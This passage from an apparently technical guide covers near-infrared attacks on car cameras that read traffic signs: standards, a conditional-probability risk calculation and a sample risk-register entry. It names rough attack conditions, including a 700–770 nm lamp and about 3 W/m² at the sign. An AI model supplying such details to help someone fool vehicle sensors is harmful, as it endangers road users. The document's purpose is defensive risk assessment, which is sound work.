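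The 2021 result also cannot be applied to every later Model 3, because the cameras may have changed. Zimmer and colleagues sent their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi, but their account of this does not include the companies' answers. A buyer should ask for the complete camera's response from 700 to 1,100 nm, and the hardware version and production dates it applies to. If the manufacturer will not provide this, the buyer can run the LED check on the car.

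### What standards can contribute

A standard may give a test method or require a risk assessment without setting a limit on near-infrared. EMVA 1288, for example, leaves the acceptable response to the buyer. ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to analyse threats and assess risks, but does not prescribe particular technical solutions. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test biometric systems against fake faces and fingerprints and how to report the results, but does not set a pass mark.

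The passport standard requires infrared-absorbing ink, which ensures that a reader can detect genuine text but does not stop the reader from also recording text that people cannot see.

For each standard in a contract, the designer should write down the edition, the wavelengths it covers and any numerical limit. If there is no limit, the designer has to base one on the strongest light source assumed. A certificate from a test that used only visible light is no evidence about infrared.

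Standards can also make test lighting repeatable. For their night tests, Kühr and colleagues aligned two car headlights according to UN Regulation No. 112, and another laboratory could do the same.

### Recording the remaining risk

The designer can now estimate how often an attack would cause harm. If $A$ is an attack, $W$ a wrong final reading, $U$ the system acting on it and $H$ harm that nobody prevents, then

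$$P(H) = P(A)\;P(W \mid A)\;P(U \mid A, W)\;P(H \mid A, W, U)$$

Each probability depends on the steps before it, so multiplying averages from separate tests can give the wrong risk. Suppose an attack causes a wrong reading 2 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at night, and the car acts on half of these readings. Suppose also that drivers fail to correct the car 10 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at night. With equal numbers of attacks by day and night, 6.3 per cent cause harm. Multiplying the averages gives 3.9 per cent, which is too low because attacks succeed more often at night, when drivers are also less likely to correct the car.

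The frequency of attacks, $P(A)$, is the hardest part to estimate. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, reports that such attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios". Its example is a printed image that still fools a classifier under different lighting. Both that example and the infrared attacks on signs and cars described here were experiments, not crimes. They show what an attacker could do, but they give no attack rate to use in a risk calculation.

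A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Sato and colleagues point out that an infrared attack is hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction, and that cars generally do not show drivers the camera's image. If a car stored the image, exposure and reading whenever its systems disagreed, investigators would have records to examine.

Without a credible attack rate, the designer should state the risk given that an attack takes place. For the invented camera, the entry could be:

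> In night mode, a lamp between 700 and 770 nm may change how the car reads a sign. No recognition test has covered this light. An attacker needs about 3 watts per square metre at the sign, and drivers may not notice it. The car therefore displays night-time sign readings but does not use them to control its speed. The head of vehicle safety accepts the remaining risk of a wrong display until the 720 nm test, which is due within six months.

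The entry names an owner and a deadline so that the gap does not stay open by default. If the test shows that a 720 nm lamp can change the reading, the designer has to either change the filter or permanently limit what the car does with its night-time readings.
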